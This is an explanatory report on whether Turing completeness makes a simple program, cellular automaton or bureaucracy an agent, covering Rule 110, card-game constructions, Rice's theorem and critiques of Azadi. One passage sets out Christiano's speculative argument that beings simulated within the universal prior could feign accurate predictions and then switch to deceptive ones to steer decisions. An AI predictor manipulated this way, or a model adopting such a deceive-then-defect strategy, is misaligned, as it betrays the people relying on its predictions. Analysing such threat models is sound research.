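# Does Turing completeness make a simple program or an institution an agent?

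## Turing machines, agents and the question

A system is Turing complete, or computationally universal, if it can simulate any Turing machine when set up suitably and given unlimited memory. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. Nobody has found a rote calculation that Turing machines cannot do, so a Turing-complete system can in effect carry out any computation. Ordinary programming languages are Turing complete. So is an office of clerks who follow written instructions and never run out of paper, and so are some systems that look far too simple, such as a row of cells that switch on and off by an eight-line rule.

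Some writers infer from a system's Turing completeness that it is an agent, or can become an open-ended one. On this view, a simple program or a bureaucracy may have goals, pursue them, and keep acquiring new ones. This inference moves from a mathematical property to a claim about what kind of thing the system is, so testing it requires definitions of both Turing completeness and agency.

### Turing machines

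Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person working out a number on paper to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, which computer scientists now call states. A tape runs through the machine. Each square of the tape has room for one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together settle everything it does next: what it prints on the square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters. The machine's whole program is therefore a finite table. If Q is the set of states and Σ the set of symbols, the table is a function

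δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a very small machine with two states and two symbols, where a blank square counts as 0.

| State | Scanned symbol | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q1 | 1 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |
| q2 | 1 | 1 | right | q1 |

When this machine starts in q1 on a blank tape, it scans a 0, prints 0, moves right and enters q2. It then scans another 0, but in q2 it prints 1, moves right and returns to q1. After four steps the tape reads 0101, and the machine repeats this pattern forever. On a blank tape it never scans a 1, so two of the table's four lines go unused.

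The symbol this machine scans doesn't affect what it does. The same encyclopedia entry also describes an adding machine, whose actions do depend on the symbol it scans. A block of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so the sum 1 + 1 starts as 11011. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right until it reaches the 0 between the blocks, changes that to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases one more 1. Three ones remain, which stand for 2. But nothing in the machine's table refers to numbers. People read the blocks as numbers, and the machine adds only under that reading.

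The definition assumes unlimited tape and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some functions a Turing machine can compute might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Strictly, then, no physical object is Turing complete. People who call a laptop or an office Turing complete mean that it would be if its memory could always grow.

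### A machine that runs other machines

Turing also showed how to build a single machine that can do the work of any other. The other machine's table is written on its tape as data. Turing coded state number i as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j as D followed by j copies of C. If the symbol 0 is numbered 0, the first line of the table above becomes DADDRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit turns this into 31335311, and turns a whole table into one long number.

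The tape of this universal machine holds the coded table in one region and, in the other, a running record of the imitated machine's tape contents, head position and current state. In each round, the universal machine finds the state and scanned symbol in the latest entry of the record and searches the coded table for the line that begins with the same pair. It then writes the next entry, making any change that line prescribes, and starts again. These steps require only finding, comparing, copying and erasing strings of letters, and Turing wrote out tables for these operations one by one.

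The universal machine reproduces the sequence 0101 and so on when given the coded table of the 0101 machine, and it adds two numbers when given them with the adding machine's table. The universal machine's own table is the same in both cases. The universal machine also makes it much easier to prove that another system is Turing complete, because one only has to show that the system can imitate one universal machine, or anything else already known to be universal.

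### The Church-Turing thesis

The step from "can imitate any Turing machine" to "can compute anything" depends on the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently in the 1930s. The thesis is that a Turing machine can do whatever an effective method can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight or ingenuity to do so.

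Turing argued that a machine can do the work of human calculators, who were then called "computers". A person doing this work can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at a glance, and pass through only finitely many states of mind that matter to the result. If the work is split into steps so small that each alters at most one symbol, a machine can match it step for step. Turing answered doubts about whether a machine's states could stand in for states of mind by pointing out that the person could instead leave a note after every step, with instructions for the next. Emil Post, another logician, published a very similar scheme in 1936, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks or unmarks them according to a list of directions.

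The office of clerks is thus close to the case the theory began with. If the clerks have unlimited paper and follow a rule book that sets out the universal machine's table, the office is Turing complete, even if no clerk understands what the office is computing.

The Church–Turing thesis is not a theorem, and Turing called the arguments for it "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". But the evidence for it is strong, because several very different definitions of computability have turned out to define exactly the same functions, and no one has found a counterexample.

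The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can work out by rote, which is a narrower subject than many people suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates it from the stronger claim that Turing machines can match every possible machine. If "possible" includes machines that break the laws of physics, the stronger claim is false. For example, a device that took half as long over each step as over the one before would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, so it could answer questions that no Turing machine can. The thesis doesn't settle whether a machine that obeys the actual laws of physics could ever do better than a Turing machine.

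The philosopher Jack Copeland uses the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that the Church-Turing thesis shows that mental processes are computable. Even specialists can make this mistake. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to an encyclopedia of the philosophy of science recounts opening the printed volume and being astonished to find the fallacy in their own entry.

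### The halting problem

No Turing machine, not even a universal one, can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given machine, started on a given tape, will ever stop. People usually credit this result to Turing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing proved a closely related result, that no machine can tell from the description of an arbitrary machine whether it will ever print a 0.

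The usual proof starts by assuming that there is a machine H which, given the description of any machine and an input for it, always reports correctly whether that machine halts on that input. Someone could then use H to build a machine D. Given the description of a machine M, D first runs H to find out whether M halts when its input is its own description. If M halts, D runs for ever, and if M runs for ever, D halts. When D is given its own description, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

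A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Particular cases may still be easy. For example, the table above shows that the 0101 machine never stops. But no single method can predict the behaviour of every Turing machine, so none can always predict the behaviour of a Turing-complete system, which can imitate any Turing machine.

### Life and Rule 110

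Two cellular automata often come up as examples in arguments about simple programs. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at every step by the same local rule.

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It has an unlimited square grid whose cells are either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. For instance, three live cells in a horizontal row become a vertical column of three. The two end cells die because they have one live neighbour each, the middle cell survives because it has two, and the cells directly above and below it become live because they have three. The same rules turn the column back into the original row at the next step.

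Rule 110 is simpler still. Its cells form a line, and each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has eight cases.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | New value of the cell |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 |

The right-hand column, read downwards, is 01101110, which is binary for 110 and gives the rule its name. The pattern grows to the left from a single 1 on an otherwise empty line, and its first five rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101 and 11111.

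Life and Rule 110 are both Turing complete. People have laid out live cells in Life so that the whole pattern works as a universal machine. Matthew Cook published a proof for Rule 110 in 2004, showing that it can simulate a simple string-rewriting system that is itself universal. Both results depend on a carefully arranged starting pattern.

### What an agent is

In this report, an agent is a system that has a goal, takes in information about its surroundings and acts to reach the goal despite a range of disturbances. A heating system with a thermostat arguably qualifies as a minimal agent. It keeps a room near 20 degrees by registering the temperature and compensating for an open window or a cold night, although it can't compensate for a power cut. Philosophers dispute what having a goal amounts to, including whether goals are facts about a system or a convenient way to predict its behavior.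 This definition is meant to be usable on either view.

The 0101 machine does the same thing whatever it scans, so if there are stray 1s on the tape ahead of it, it prints the correct sequence over them. This looks a little like overcoming a disturbance. But if someone erases a 1 behind it, the gap stays there permanently, because the machine never moves left and no line of its table depends on whether the earlier part of the sequence is intact.

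An open-ended agent can also keep taking up new goals or new kinds of behaviour with no limit fixed in advance, which the thermostat cannot do. Running forever, or even constantly producing something new, is not enough. A Turing machine that prints the digits of π never falls into a repeating cycle, but it only ever does one kind of thing. Universal machines are harder to classify. They can run any program, but in the standard construction someone else has to put the program on the tape. Much of the disagreement is about whether the ability to run any program has anything to do with taking up a goal.

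### The inference

Put as an argument, the reasoning from universality to agency is this:

1. A Turing machine can compute an agent's behaviour.
2. This system can compute anything that a Turing machine can compute.
3. So this system can behave as an agent.
4. So this system is an agent.

Premise 1 does not follow from the Church-Turing thesis, because the thesis covers rote calculation and most of what agents do is something else. How much support the premise needs depends on which agents it covers. It is obviously true of a thermostat, but applied to human beings it is a substantial hypothesis about the mind. Anyone who wants the conclusion to apply to open-ended agents like humans has to defend the premise on grounds other than the thesis.

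There is a wrinkle about input as well. The Turing machines described above have their whole input on the tape at the start, while an agent takes in information as it goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a recent argument that the Turing machine model is for this reason a poor account of how interactive computation works, though the argument does not imply that interactive systems can compute more. One repair is to treat an agent's behaviour as a function f that takes everything observed up to time t and yields the next action:

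aₜ = f(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ).

If f is computable, a Turing machine can compute each action in turn, but something else must supply the observations and carry out the actions.

Premise 2 is true by definition of any Turing-complete system, provided "can" means that the system would compute these things if it had unlimited memory and someone had set it up to do so.

Both points bear on the step to 3. A system can work out what an agent would do without doing it, as when a thermostat's program runs with no heater attached. A defender may answer that the system can simulate the room along with the thermostat, so that the simulated agent acts on simulated surroundings. That answer is reasonable, but it makes 3 a claim about something inside the simulation, and it needs an argument that an agent in a simulated room is an agent in the sense that matters. The word "can" also carries over from premise 2,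 so 3 means at most that the system can be set up to behave as an agent.

The argument does not support the step from 3 to 4. With the coded table of the 0101 machine on its tape, the universal machine is still Turing complete and can still do everything it could do in the sense of 3, but it is producing only an alternating string of digits. It may still be an agent, but the four lines give no reason to think so, and anyone who asserts 4 must be relying on a further premise. That premise might be that having the capacity for agency is enough to make something an agent, that any process above a certain level of computational sophistication is on a par with a mind, whatever it computes, or that a system of this kind, left to itself, will eventually run an agent. These premises need different arguments.

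The argument also tends to change its subject partway through. "Life is Turing complete" is about a rule together with all its possible starting patterns, whereas a candidate for agency in Life would more naturally be one pattern of cells, on one grid, over some stretch of time. Likewise, the clerks with their rule book and paper make up a universal system, but the thing with a goal, if there is one, might be the particular procedure they are running this year.

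### Three claims

The conclusion splits into three claims. The possibility claim is that someone could set up a Turing-complete system to run an agent. The identity claim is that a Turing-complete system is an agent because it is Turing complete. The emergence claim is that agents will arise in such a system without anyone designing them.

The three claims differ in logical form. Let A(s) mean that the system, started from arrangement s, comes to run an agent. The possibility claim is that A(s) holds for at least one s. The emergence claim is that A(s) holds for most arrangements, or at least typical ones, within some class that nobody chose with agents in mind. This claim is vague until its defender specifies the class, the size of the system and how long it runs. The identity claim is that the system is an agent because of what it could compute, whatever it is actually computing, so it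 does not depend on s. Premises 1 and 2, with the gap about simulation filled in, support only the possibility claim.

The three claims are easy to confuse in informal writing, because a sentence such as "a universal system can become an open-ended agent" can express more than one of them. A writer can mean the emergence claim when drawing conclusions, then say they meant only the possibility claim when challenged.

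Proofs of universality bear on the possibility claim, and undecidability results limit what anyone could establish in general about what a universal system will do. A pattern built in an artificial world such as Life could support a more demanding form of the possibility claim if it acted on its surroundings as well as calculating. Experiments are the natural way to test the emergence claim. Researchers can fill a simulated world with random programs or random cells, let it run, and look for anything that behaves as if it had a goal. A negative result would be weak evidence against the claim, since the world may have been too small or the run too short.

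Experiments of that kind cannot settle the identity claim, because people who agree about everything a system does may still disagree about whether a capacity alone makes it an agent. Answering that question takes philosophical analysis, which is also needed to define what would count as a goal in the experiments. The identity claim is false if something that is not Turing complete can be an agent.

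Real organisations are the hardest evidence to interpret. They follow written rules and keep records, and many seem to pursue goals, but they consist of people who had goals before they joined. The informative cases are those in which an organisation acts on attitudes that its members do not hold individually, and those in which software does the work that clerks used to do.

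## What a proof of Turing completeness guarantees

A proof that a system is Turing complete usually describes how to turn any Turing machine, together with its tape, into a starting arrangement for the system, and how to read the machine's progress from the system's behavior. The guarantee holds only if someone has set up the system this way. That can take a lot of work even when the system is as simple as Rule 110, which has only eight cases.

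### How Rule 110 imitates a Turing machine

Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, and Matthew Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Cook showed that Rule 110 can simulate cyclic tag systems, which can simulate tag systems, which can simulate Turing machines.

A tag system works on a string of symbols. At each step it looks at the first symbol, adds to the end of the string whatever its rule for that symbol prescribes, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, mentions one by Liesbeth De Mol that has only three rules:

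A → CY, C → A, Y → AAA.

This system deletes two symbols at a time. If it starts on AAA, the string becomes ACY, then YCY, then YAAA, then AAAAA. If it starts on AA, the string becomes CY and then A. The rules eventually turn a string of n As into n/2 As if n is even, and into (3n + 1)/2 As if n is odd and above 1.

A cyclic tag system is simpler still. It works on a string of 1s and 0s and cycles through a list of other strings. At each step it deletes the first digit of its string, adds the current string from the list to the end if that digit was a 1, and moves to the next string in the list. De Mol's system can be converted by writing A as 100, C as 010 and Y as 001. The list is then 010001 (for CY), 100 (for A), 100100100 (for AAA) and three empty strings. The string AA becomes 100100. Its first digit is a 1, so the system adds 010001 to the end. The next two digits are 0s, so it adds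 nothing. The next three digits also add nothing, because the current string is empty at each of those steps. This leaves 010001, or CY, as in the original system.

Rule 110 must do all this with rows of cells. The pattern 00010011011111, repeated forever in both directions, forms a stable background that shifts four cells to the left at each step. Small irregular patches, called gliders, can move across this background or stay still. A row of stationary gliders stores the cyclic tag system's string, with different gaps for 1s and 0s. Gliders arriving from the right carry the strings on the list, and those arriving from the left act as clock pulses.

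The front of each arriving string hits the leading stored symbol and destroys it. If the symbol was a 1, the collision leaves a structure that lets the rest of the arriving string through. The string's gliders cross the stored symbols without changing them, meet a clock pulse on the far side and stop there as new stored symbols. If the symbol was a 0, the collision produces a structure that erases the arriving string.

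### What the designer supplies

All this requires a specially prepared row of cells, and Cook wrote out the construction as a compiler that turns a Turing machine and its tape into that starting row. The outcome of a collision depends on the distance between the gliders. For collisions with stored symbols, it depends on the remainder when a certain distance is divided by 4, and for collisions with clock pulses, on the remainder when it is divided by 6. The strings on the list generally need lengths that are multiples of six, and the clock pulses must be far enough apart that they never run into stored symbols by mistake. Cook's design of February 1994 contained an error that would have required an odd number to equal an even one, and it took some weeks to find and fix.

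The starting row is also infinite. Its central stretch holds the data, one pattern repeats forever to the left, and another, which contains the program, repeats forever to the right. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) call machines "weakly universal" if they need repeating patterns like these instead of a blank tape.

Someone must also decide what counts as an answer. A cellular automaton never stops, and *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) notes that small Turing machines based on Rule 110 have no provision for halting. Cook's compiler ensures that the sequence 01101001101000 appears somewhere in the row if and only if the original Turing machine halts. An observer must know to look for this sequence, because otherwise it looks like just another collision.

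The designer supplies the program in the starting row, but Rule 110 runs it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) requires that encoding the input and decoding the output be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the system. Otherwise a sufficiently clever encoder could make almost anything look like a computer. The paper proves that for Rule 110, encoding and decoding take time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Many computations take far longer than that, so in those cases Rule 110, rather than the compiler, must be doing most of the computing.

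### The cost in time

Cook's original simulation was exponentially slow because it converted Turing machines to tag systems using a 1960s method by John Cocke and Marvin Minsky. A tag system processes its string in passes and can store very little information along the way, so it can't easily detect which symbols are next to each other. Cocke and Minsky avoided this problem by treating the tape on each side of the head as a large number and representing it with that many copies of a single symbol. In Cook's version, thirty squares of a two-symbol tape become more than 10¹⁸ copies, and the system has to process all of them to simulate one step.

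Neary and Woods removed this obstacle in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), which showed that Rule 110 can simulate Turing machines in polynomial time. In their method, the system finds the square next to the head by ruling out every second square, then every second one of those left, and so on until only the right one remains. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the tape's length, so the system doesn't need to turn the tape into an enormous number. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), a Turing machine computation of t steps then takes Rule 110 on the order of t³ log t steps. Ignoring a constant factor, a computation of a thousand steps would take roughly ten billion.

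A proof of universality does not by itself guarantee speed. Between 2004 and 2006, Rule 110 was known to be able to run any program, including one for an agent, but the only known method would have been too slow for an agent that had to respond to anything in time.

### Finite memory

These constructions also assume unlimited memory, which no physical system has. A device with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ configurations. If it follows a fixed rule and receives no input, it must return to an earlier configuration within 2ⁿ steps, and from then on it repeats. For example, a ring of ten Rule 110 cells has 1,024 configurations, so it enters a cycle within 1,024 steps from any starting configuration.

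A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 64 billion bits, so it has 2 to the power of about 64 billion possible configurations. That number is finite, so the laptop is still a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states and no further memory. Input does not change this, because the next state still depends only on the current state and the input. Buying more memory does not change it either, because the supply of matter eventually runs out.

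In principle, then, one can solve the halting problem for a closed physical machine by running it for as many steps as it has configurations and seeing whether it has stopped. Nobody could do this for a laptop, which is why computer scientists find it more useful to treat a laptop as a Turing machine, with unlimited tape. But no physical object has unlimited memory, so the identity claim, taken literally, applies to none of them. Its defender has to say that a real system is an agent because of what it would compute if it had more memory than it ever will.

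### Universality by accident

Some systems are universal although nobody designed them to be. A well-known example is the trading card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which players fight with creatures and spells printed on cards. In *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a universal Turing machine with 2 states and 18 symbols inside a two-player game, using a tournament-legal deck.

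Creatures serve as the tape. Each creature's type stands for a symbol, and its strength gives its distance from the head, so the weakest creature on the tape is the square that the machine is reading. A spell that weakens every creature kills this one, and its death triggers another card. The players have used other cards to edit that card's text so that it creates a Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. This corresponds to the instruction "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18" in a Turing machine's table. Further spells strengthen the creatures on one side and weaken those on the other, which amounts to moving the head.

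Once the board is set up, all the remaining moves are forced. One player, Alice, wins if the machine halts, and otherwise the game is a draw, so no algorithm can determine the result of every such game.

*Riftbound is Turing Complete* (Dalaklis and Fields, 2026) gives a much newer example. *Riftbound* is a card game first released in 2025, and the paper's construction runs any Turing machine with seven states and four symbols, including a universal one, within a single turn. Here the player has to follow a prescribed strategy. Dalaklis and Fields only allow strategies that depend on the state of the game. This excludes a cheat in which the player privately works out whether a Turing machine halts and concedes if it does, because the player would then be doing all the computing.

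Both constructions are easy to disrupt. Dalaklis and Fields assume that the opponent leaves the board alone while the player sets up the machine. An earlier *Magic* construction by Churchill relied on cards whose effects players may decline, and declining one could stop the machine or change what it computed. The 2019 version removes those choices. Cook's gliders also depend on their exact spacing. These machines compute correctly because someone has made sure that nothing disturbs them, whereas an agent has to cope with disturbances. One can program a universal machine to correct errors, but universality doesn't require it.

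### One machine, two tapes

A universal machine is universal whatever program is on its tape. The program might print 1 forever, or it might play chess well, reading the opponent's moves from one part of the tape and writing its replies to another part.

If universality made the machine an agent, it would be an agent in both cases, but its goal in the first would be hard to identify. If someone then edits the chess program to choose the worst move it can find instead of the best, the machine plays to lose. The machine is universal in all three cases, but it has no goal in the first, aims to win in the second and aims to lose in the third, so universality cannot determine the goal.

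A proof of Turing completeness also doesn't guarantee that a system is connected to the world. A universal machine can run a chess program without an opponent, reading from a list of moves that someone wrote on its tape in advance.

A defender of the identity claim might answer that the agent is the machine together with its tape. That view is sensible, but it gives up the claim, because universality no longer explains why the combination is an agent. A special-purpose machine that could only play chess would make the same moves in the same positions, so there would be equally good reason to call it an agent.

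A sleeping chess player is still a chess player because she has already learned the game. A universal machine without a chess program is more like someone who has never heard of chess but could be taught it, so the reply that abilities count even when nobody is using them doesn't show that the machine has this one. Even the untaught person is better placed than the machine, because she can look for a teacher, while the machine can't play chess until someone changes its tape.

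Universality does not guarantee self-reproduction, although people often associate the two. John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton of the 1940s contained a universal computer, but Cotler and colleagues constructed a universal cellular automaton and proved that no active pattern in it can produce an unlimited number of working copies of itself. Their automaton is a line of cells on which Turing machine heads can move, each marking the cells it leaves. A head halts at once if it comes close to another head or enters a cell that another has marked. A single head can carry out any computation, but the heads cannot pass anything on to each other.

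One of these heads could still simulate the Game of Life with a self-copying pattern in it. The copies would exist as data on that head's tape, and the automaton's own cells would contain just the one working head. A proof of universality guarantees only that such copies can exist inside a simulation.

### Rice's theorem

Even if agency depends on the program, there may be no general test for it. A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of input-output behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is a property of input-output behaviour if any two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. A large class of definitions make pursuing a goal a property of this kind, and under those definitions no algorithm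 can determine for every program whether it pursues a goal.

The proof turns such an algorithm into a solution to the halting problem. Take a property that a program which never outputs anything lacks, and let G be some program that has it. Given any machine M and input w, write a new program Q that does the following with its own input x:

1. Run M on w, and ignore the result.
2. If M halts, run G on x and output whatever G outputs.

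If M halts on w, then Q behaves exactly like G and has the property. If M never halts on w, then Q never outputs anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide whether Q has the property could therefore be used to decide whether M halts on w, and no algorithm can do that for every M and w. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

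Rice's theorem covers goal pursuit if goal pursuit is defined by behaviour. For example, a program might have the property of always switching a heater on when the latest temperature reading is below 19 degrees and off when it is above 21. A working thermostat program has this property and a program that never outputs anything lacks it, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. The same is true of more ambitious definitions of a goal that refer only to inputs and outputs. Churchill and colleagues use the theorem similarly to show that no algorithm can always tell whether two strategies for *Magic* are equivalent.

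As with the halting problem, particular cases can be easy, and engineers often prove things about particular programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or inner workings, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, so anyone who defines goals by a program's inner workings needs a different argument. The theorem also leaves open whether there is a fact about what each program pursues. It shows only that no single method can find that fact in every case.

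Rice's theorem doesn't support the identity claim, although people sometimes treat a system's unpredictability as a sign that it has a will of its own. The theorem covers only non-trivial properties, which some programs have and others lack, so applying it to agency assumes that some programs aren't agents. If running on a universal machine were enough to make a program an agent, every program would be one, and an algorithm could get every case right by always answering yes.

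### Sloman and Wegner

The philosopher Aaron Sloman has argued that people who study minds should stop caring about Turing machines. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996) he objects that the Turing machine notion of computation is too general to explain mental processes, since many computations involve nothing mental and some, considered as mathematical objects, are not processes that happen over time.

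*The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002) adds a historical argument. Sloman traces computers back to two older lines of development, machines that automate physical processes and machines that operate on abstract things such as numbers. He argues that the distinctions that matter for intelligence are ones that engineers know well and the theory of computation mostly leaves out. One is between ballistic control, where a system launches an action and can no longer adjust it, and online control, where it keeps correcting the action. A thermostat that checks the temperature every minute uses online control, whereas a heater on a fixed timer doesn't and will keep heating a room that is already too hot. This difference doesn't depend on whether either device is Turing complete.

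Sloman's objection is a convincing criticism of the identity claim, but it goes too far if it means that universality is of no interest to anyone building an agent. An engineer can put a new control program on an existing computer, instead of building a new machine, because the computer is universal up to the limits of its memory. That is a large practical benefit, and it falls under the possibility claim.

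From the 1990s onwards, the computer scientist Peter Wegner raised a different objection, about systems that take in information while they run. An airline booking system, for example, never finishes, and its customers' later requests may depend on its earlier responses. Wegner concluded that interaction is more powerful than algorithms, and that Turing machines are therefore an inadequate model of interactive systems.

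The standard reply is that each round of interaction is still an ordinary computation. Adding a memory m turns the earlier function f, which took in every observation so far, into a computable function g that needs only the latest one:

(mₜ, aₜ) = g(mₜ₋₁, oₜ).

A Turing machine that keeps its tape from one round to the next can compute g as often as necessary, even if later observations are not supplied in advance or depend on its earlier actions.

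A defender of Wegner may say that the system and its surroundings can together do something no Turing machine could, but that depends on the surroundings. If they follow computable rules, one Turing machine can simulate both the system and its surroundings. If they don't, for instance because one of the customers somehow always knows whether any given program halts, the extra power comes from that customer, and the interaction only transmits it.

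A milder version of Wegner's point still holds. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, which draws on work by Dina Goldin and Wegner, accepts the Church-Turing thesis and does not claim that any machine can compute more than a Turing machine. It argues that standard Turing machines and the way they operate are not enough for understanding sophisticated computational tasks. This seems right for agents. The function g describes how a booking system would respond to any request, and it is the same function whether or not the system is connected to customers.

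### Short programs that contain worlds

All the constructions so far need somebody to write the program, but there is a stronger version of the possibility claim in which nobody has to write the agent. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an argument of this sort in 2016 about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction.

The universal prior treats every program for a universal machine as a possible explanation of the data, and gives shorter programs more weight. The total weight of a string of data x is

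m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. (The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total finite.) A program that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. How long a program takes to run makes no difference.

Christiano began with the idea that some short programs simulate whole worlds. Such a program needs to contain the laws of a world, its initial state and an instruction for reading output from some place in it. If the laws are simple, the program can be short even if the world is vast and lasts for billions of years. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these worlds. They might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and identify places in their own world from which a short program would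 read its output. They could write correct predictions there for as long as it suited them, then switch to predictions that would influence the decisions in their favour. Christiano concluded that such beings might control a significant share of the prior's weight.

The argument is speculative at several points. The beings would have to guess a great deal about people they could never observe, and the program needs extra bits to specify where to read the output, which lowers its weight. No one can compute the universal prior exactly, so the danger would arise only for a predictor that approximated it closely enough. But the opening steps require much weaker assumptions. If our universe's physics is computable and has a short description, then at least one short program simulates a world containing agents, without a programmer having to put them there.

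That result is strong if its premise is true, but it shows only that some short programs simulate worlds containing agents. We can't infer that any given short program does. The program that prints 0101 forever, for example, is shorter than any simulation of a universe and contains no agents. Even when a program does simulate agents, the goals belong to those agents. Two of them may want opposite things, and computing them both doesn't give the program either goal.

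A small program can run every other program by turns. It gives the first program one step, then the first two programs a step each, then the first three, and so on, so it eventually carries out every step of every program. If any program runs an agent, this one does too, but it also runs a chess player that plays to win, one that plays to lose, and infinitely many programs that print only 1s.

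## Whether an agent has to be Turing complete

Turing completeness does not make a system an agent, since a Turing-complete machine may do nothing but print 1s. But every agent might still need to be Turing complete. If so, proving that a system is not Turing complete would show that it is not an agent, which would rule out thermostats.

In the preprint *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to prove a claim of this kind. The argument fails at several points, but it is worth following because its mistakes are easy to make.

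### Azadi's theorems

Azadi calls a system autonomous if it can regulate itself and pursue objectives, and formalizes this definition. In Theorem 1, Azadi claims that an autonomous system able to achieve arbitrary goals in a complex enough environment must be Turing complete, and in Theorem 2 that questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. Azadi also accepts the biologist Johannes Jaeger's view that algorithms cannot be agents, so Theorem 1 would at most make Turing completeness necessary for agency.

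Two later papers discuss the argument without testing its proofs. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) repeats Theorem 1 while building a definition of agency for use in AI safety. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) contrasts Azadi's approach with starting from an independent account of agency and only then working out what follows for computation. The errors described here were found by checking the second version of Azadi's text (June 2025), not in a published reply.

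The proof of Theorem 1 shows that some systems that meet the definition of autonomy can be configured as a universal machine. The theorem needs all of them to be universal. Let D(s) mean that system s meets the definition and U(s) that s is Turing complete. The proof supports

there is an s such that D(s) and U(s),

whereas the theorem requires

for every s, if D(s) then U(s).

Even if some agents are Turing complete, it doesn't follow that something has to be Turing complete to be an agent.

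Suppose the condition about arbitrary goals means that, for any computable function f, someone can give the system the goal of answering f(n) whenever it sees the number n, and the system will achieve it. Such a system is universal, but only because the condition already requires it to compute everything computable. The condition can't be broader than this. One possible goal is to say correctly, of every program, whether it halts. No Turing machine can achieve that, so if "arbitrary" covered such goals, the theorem would be about systems that no Turing machine could match.

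Theorem 1 is true on the narrower reading, but it implies little about ordinary agents. A guide dog, for example, pursues goals in a complicated environment, though nobody thinks it could learn to factorise large numbers.

Theorem 2 leaves out the condition about arbitrary goals. Even a sound proof of Theorem 1 would not apply to a system with one fixed goal, so it could not support a claim about every autonomous system.

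### A thermostat in a small room

A thermostat is a counterexample to Theorem 2. Suppose it has two internal states, heater on and heater off, and the room has 20 possible temperatures, from 11 to 30 degrees. At each step, the thermostat switches the heater on if the temperature is below 19 degrees, switches it off if the temperature is above 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. The room then warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one if it is off, but never goes below 11 or above 30.

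The thermostat and the room together have 2 × 20 = 40 states, so they must enter a cycle within 40 steps, just as the ring of ten Rule 110 cells must eventually enter one. If the room starts at 15 degrees with the heater off, it warms to 22, cools to 18 and starts to warm again. At the twelfth step it is at 19 degrees with the heater on, as it was at the fourth, so it will keep moving between 18 and 22 degrees forever.

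Watching this room for 12 steps is enough to show that it will never reach 25 degrees. The same method shows whether the system will reach any given state from any given start. Yet a thermostat arguably meets the working definition of an agent.

Real rooms are less orderly. For example, someone might open a window at any step, cooling the room by a further two degrees. We then can't predict the temperature at step 50 without knowing what happens to the window, but we can still find out whether some sequence of openings would bring the room down to 12 degrees. We mark the starting state, then every state that can follow it with the window open or shut, then every state that can follow those, and stop when a round adds nothing new. This takes at most 40 rounds.

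The same questions are decidable in principle for any closed deterministic system with finite memory, even one as large as a laptop, so it would not help Azadi to reply that a thermostat is too simple to be truly autonomous. To exclude every such system, the definition would have to require unlimited memory, which would exclude people too.

A thermostat's surroundings can make questions about its behaviour undecidable. Suppose the room stays at 20 degrees until a computer outside, with unlimited memory, finishes running some program and then chills the room. No algorithm can determine for every program whether the heater will ever come on, because that would solve the halting problem. This is true even though the thermostat still has only two states. Nor can any algorithm determine for every program whether a brick in the same room will ever cool below 19 degrees. Azadi's account, as Clech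 describes it, derives conditions for autonomous behaviour partly from the coupling between an agent and its environment. But coupling to a universal system can make some questions about any object undecidable, so such coupling can't distinguish agents from bricks.

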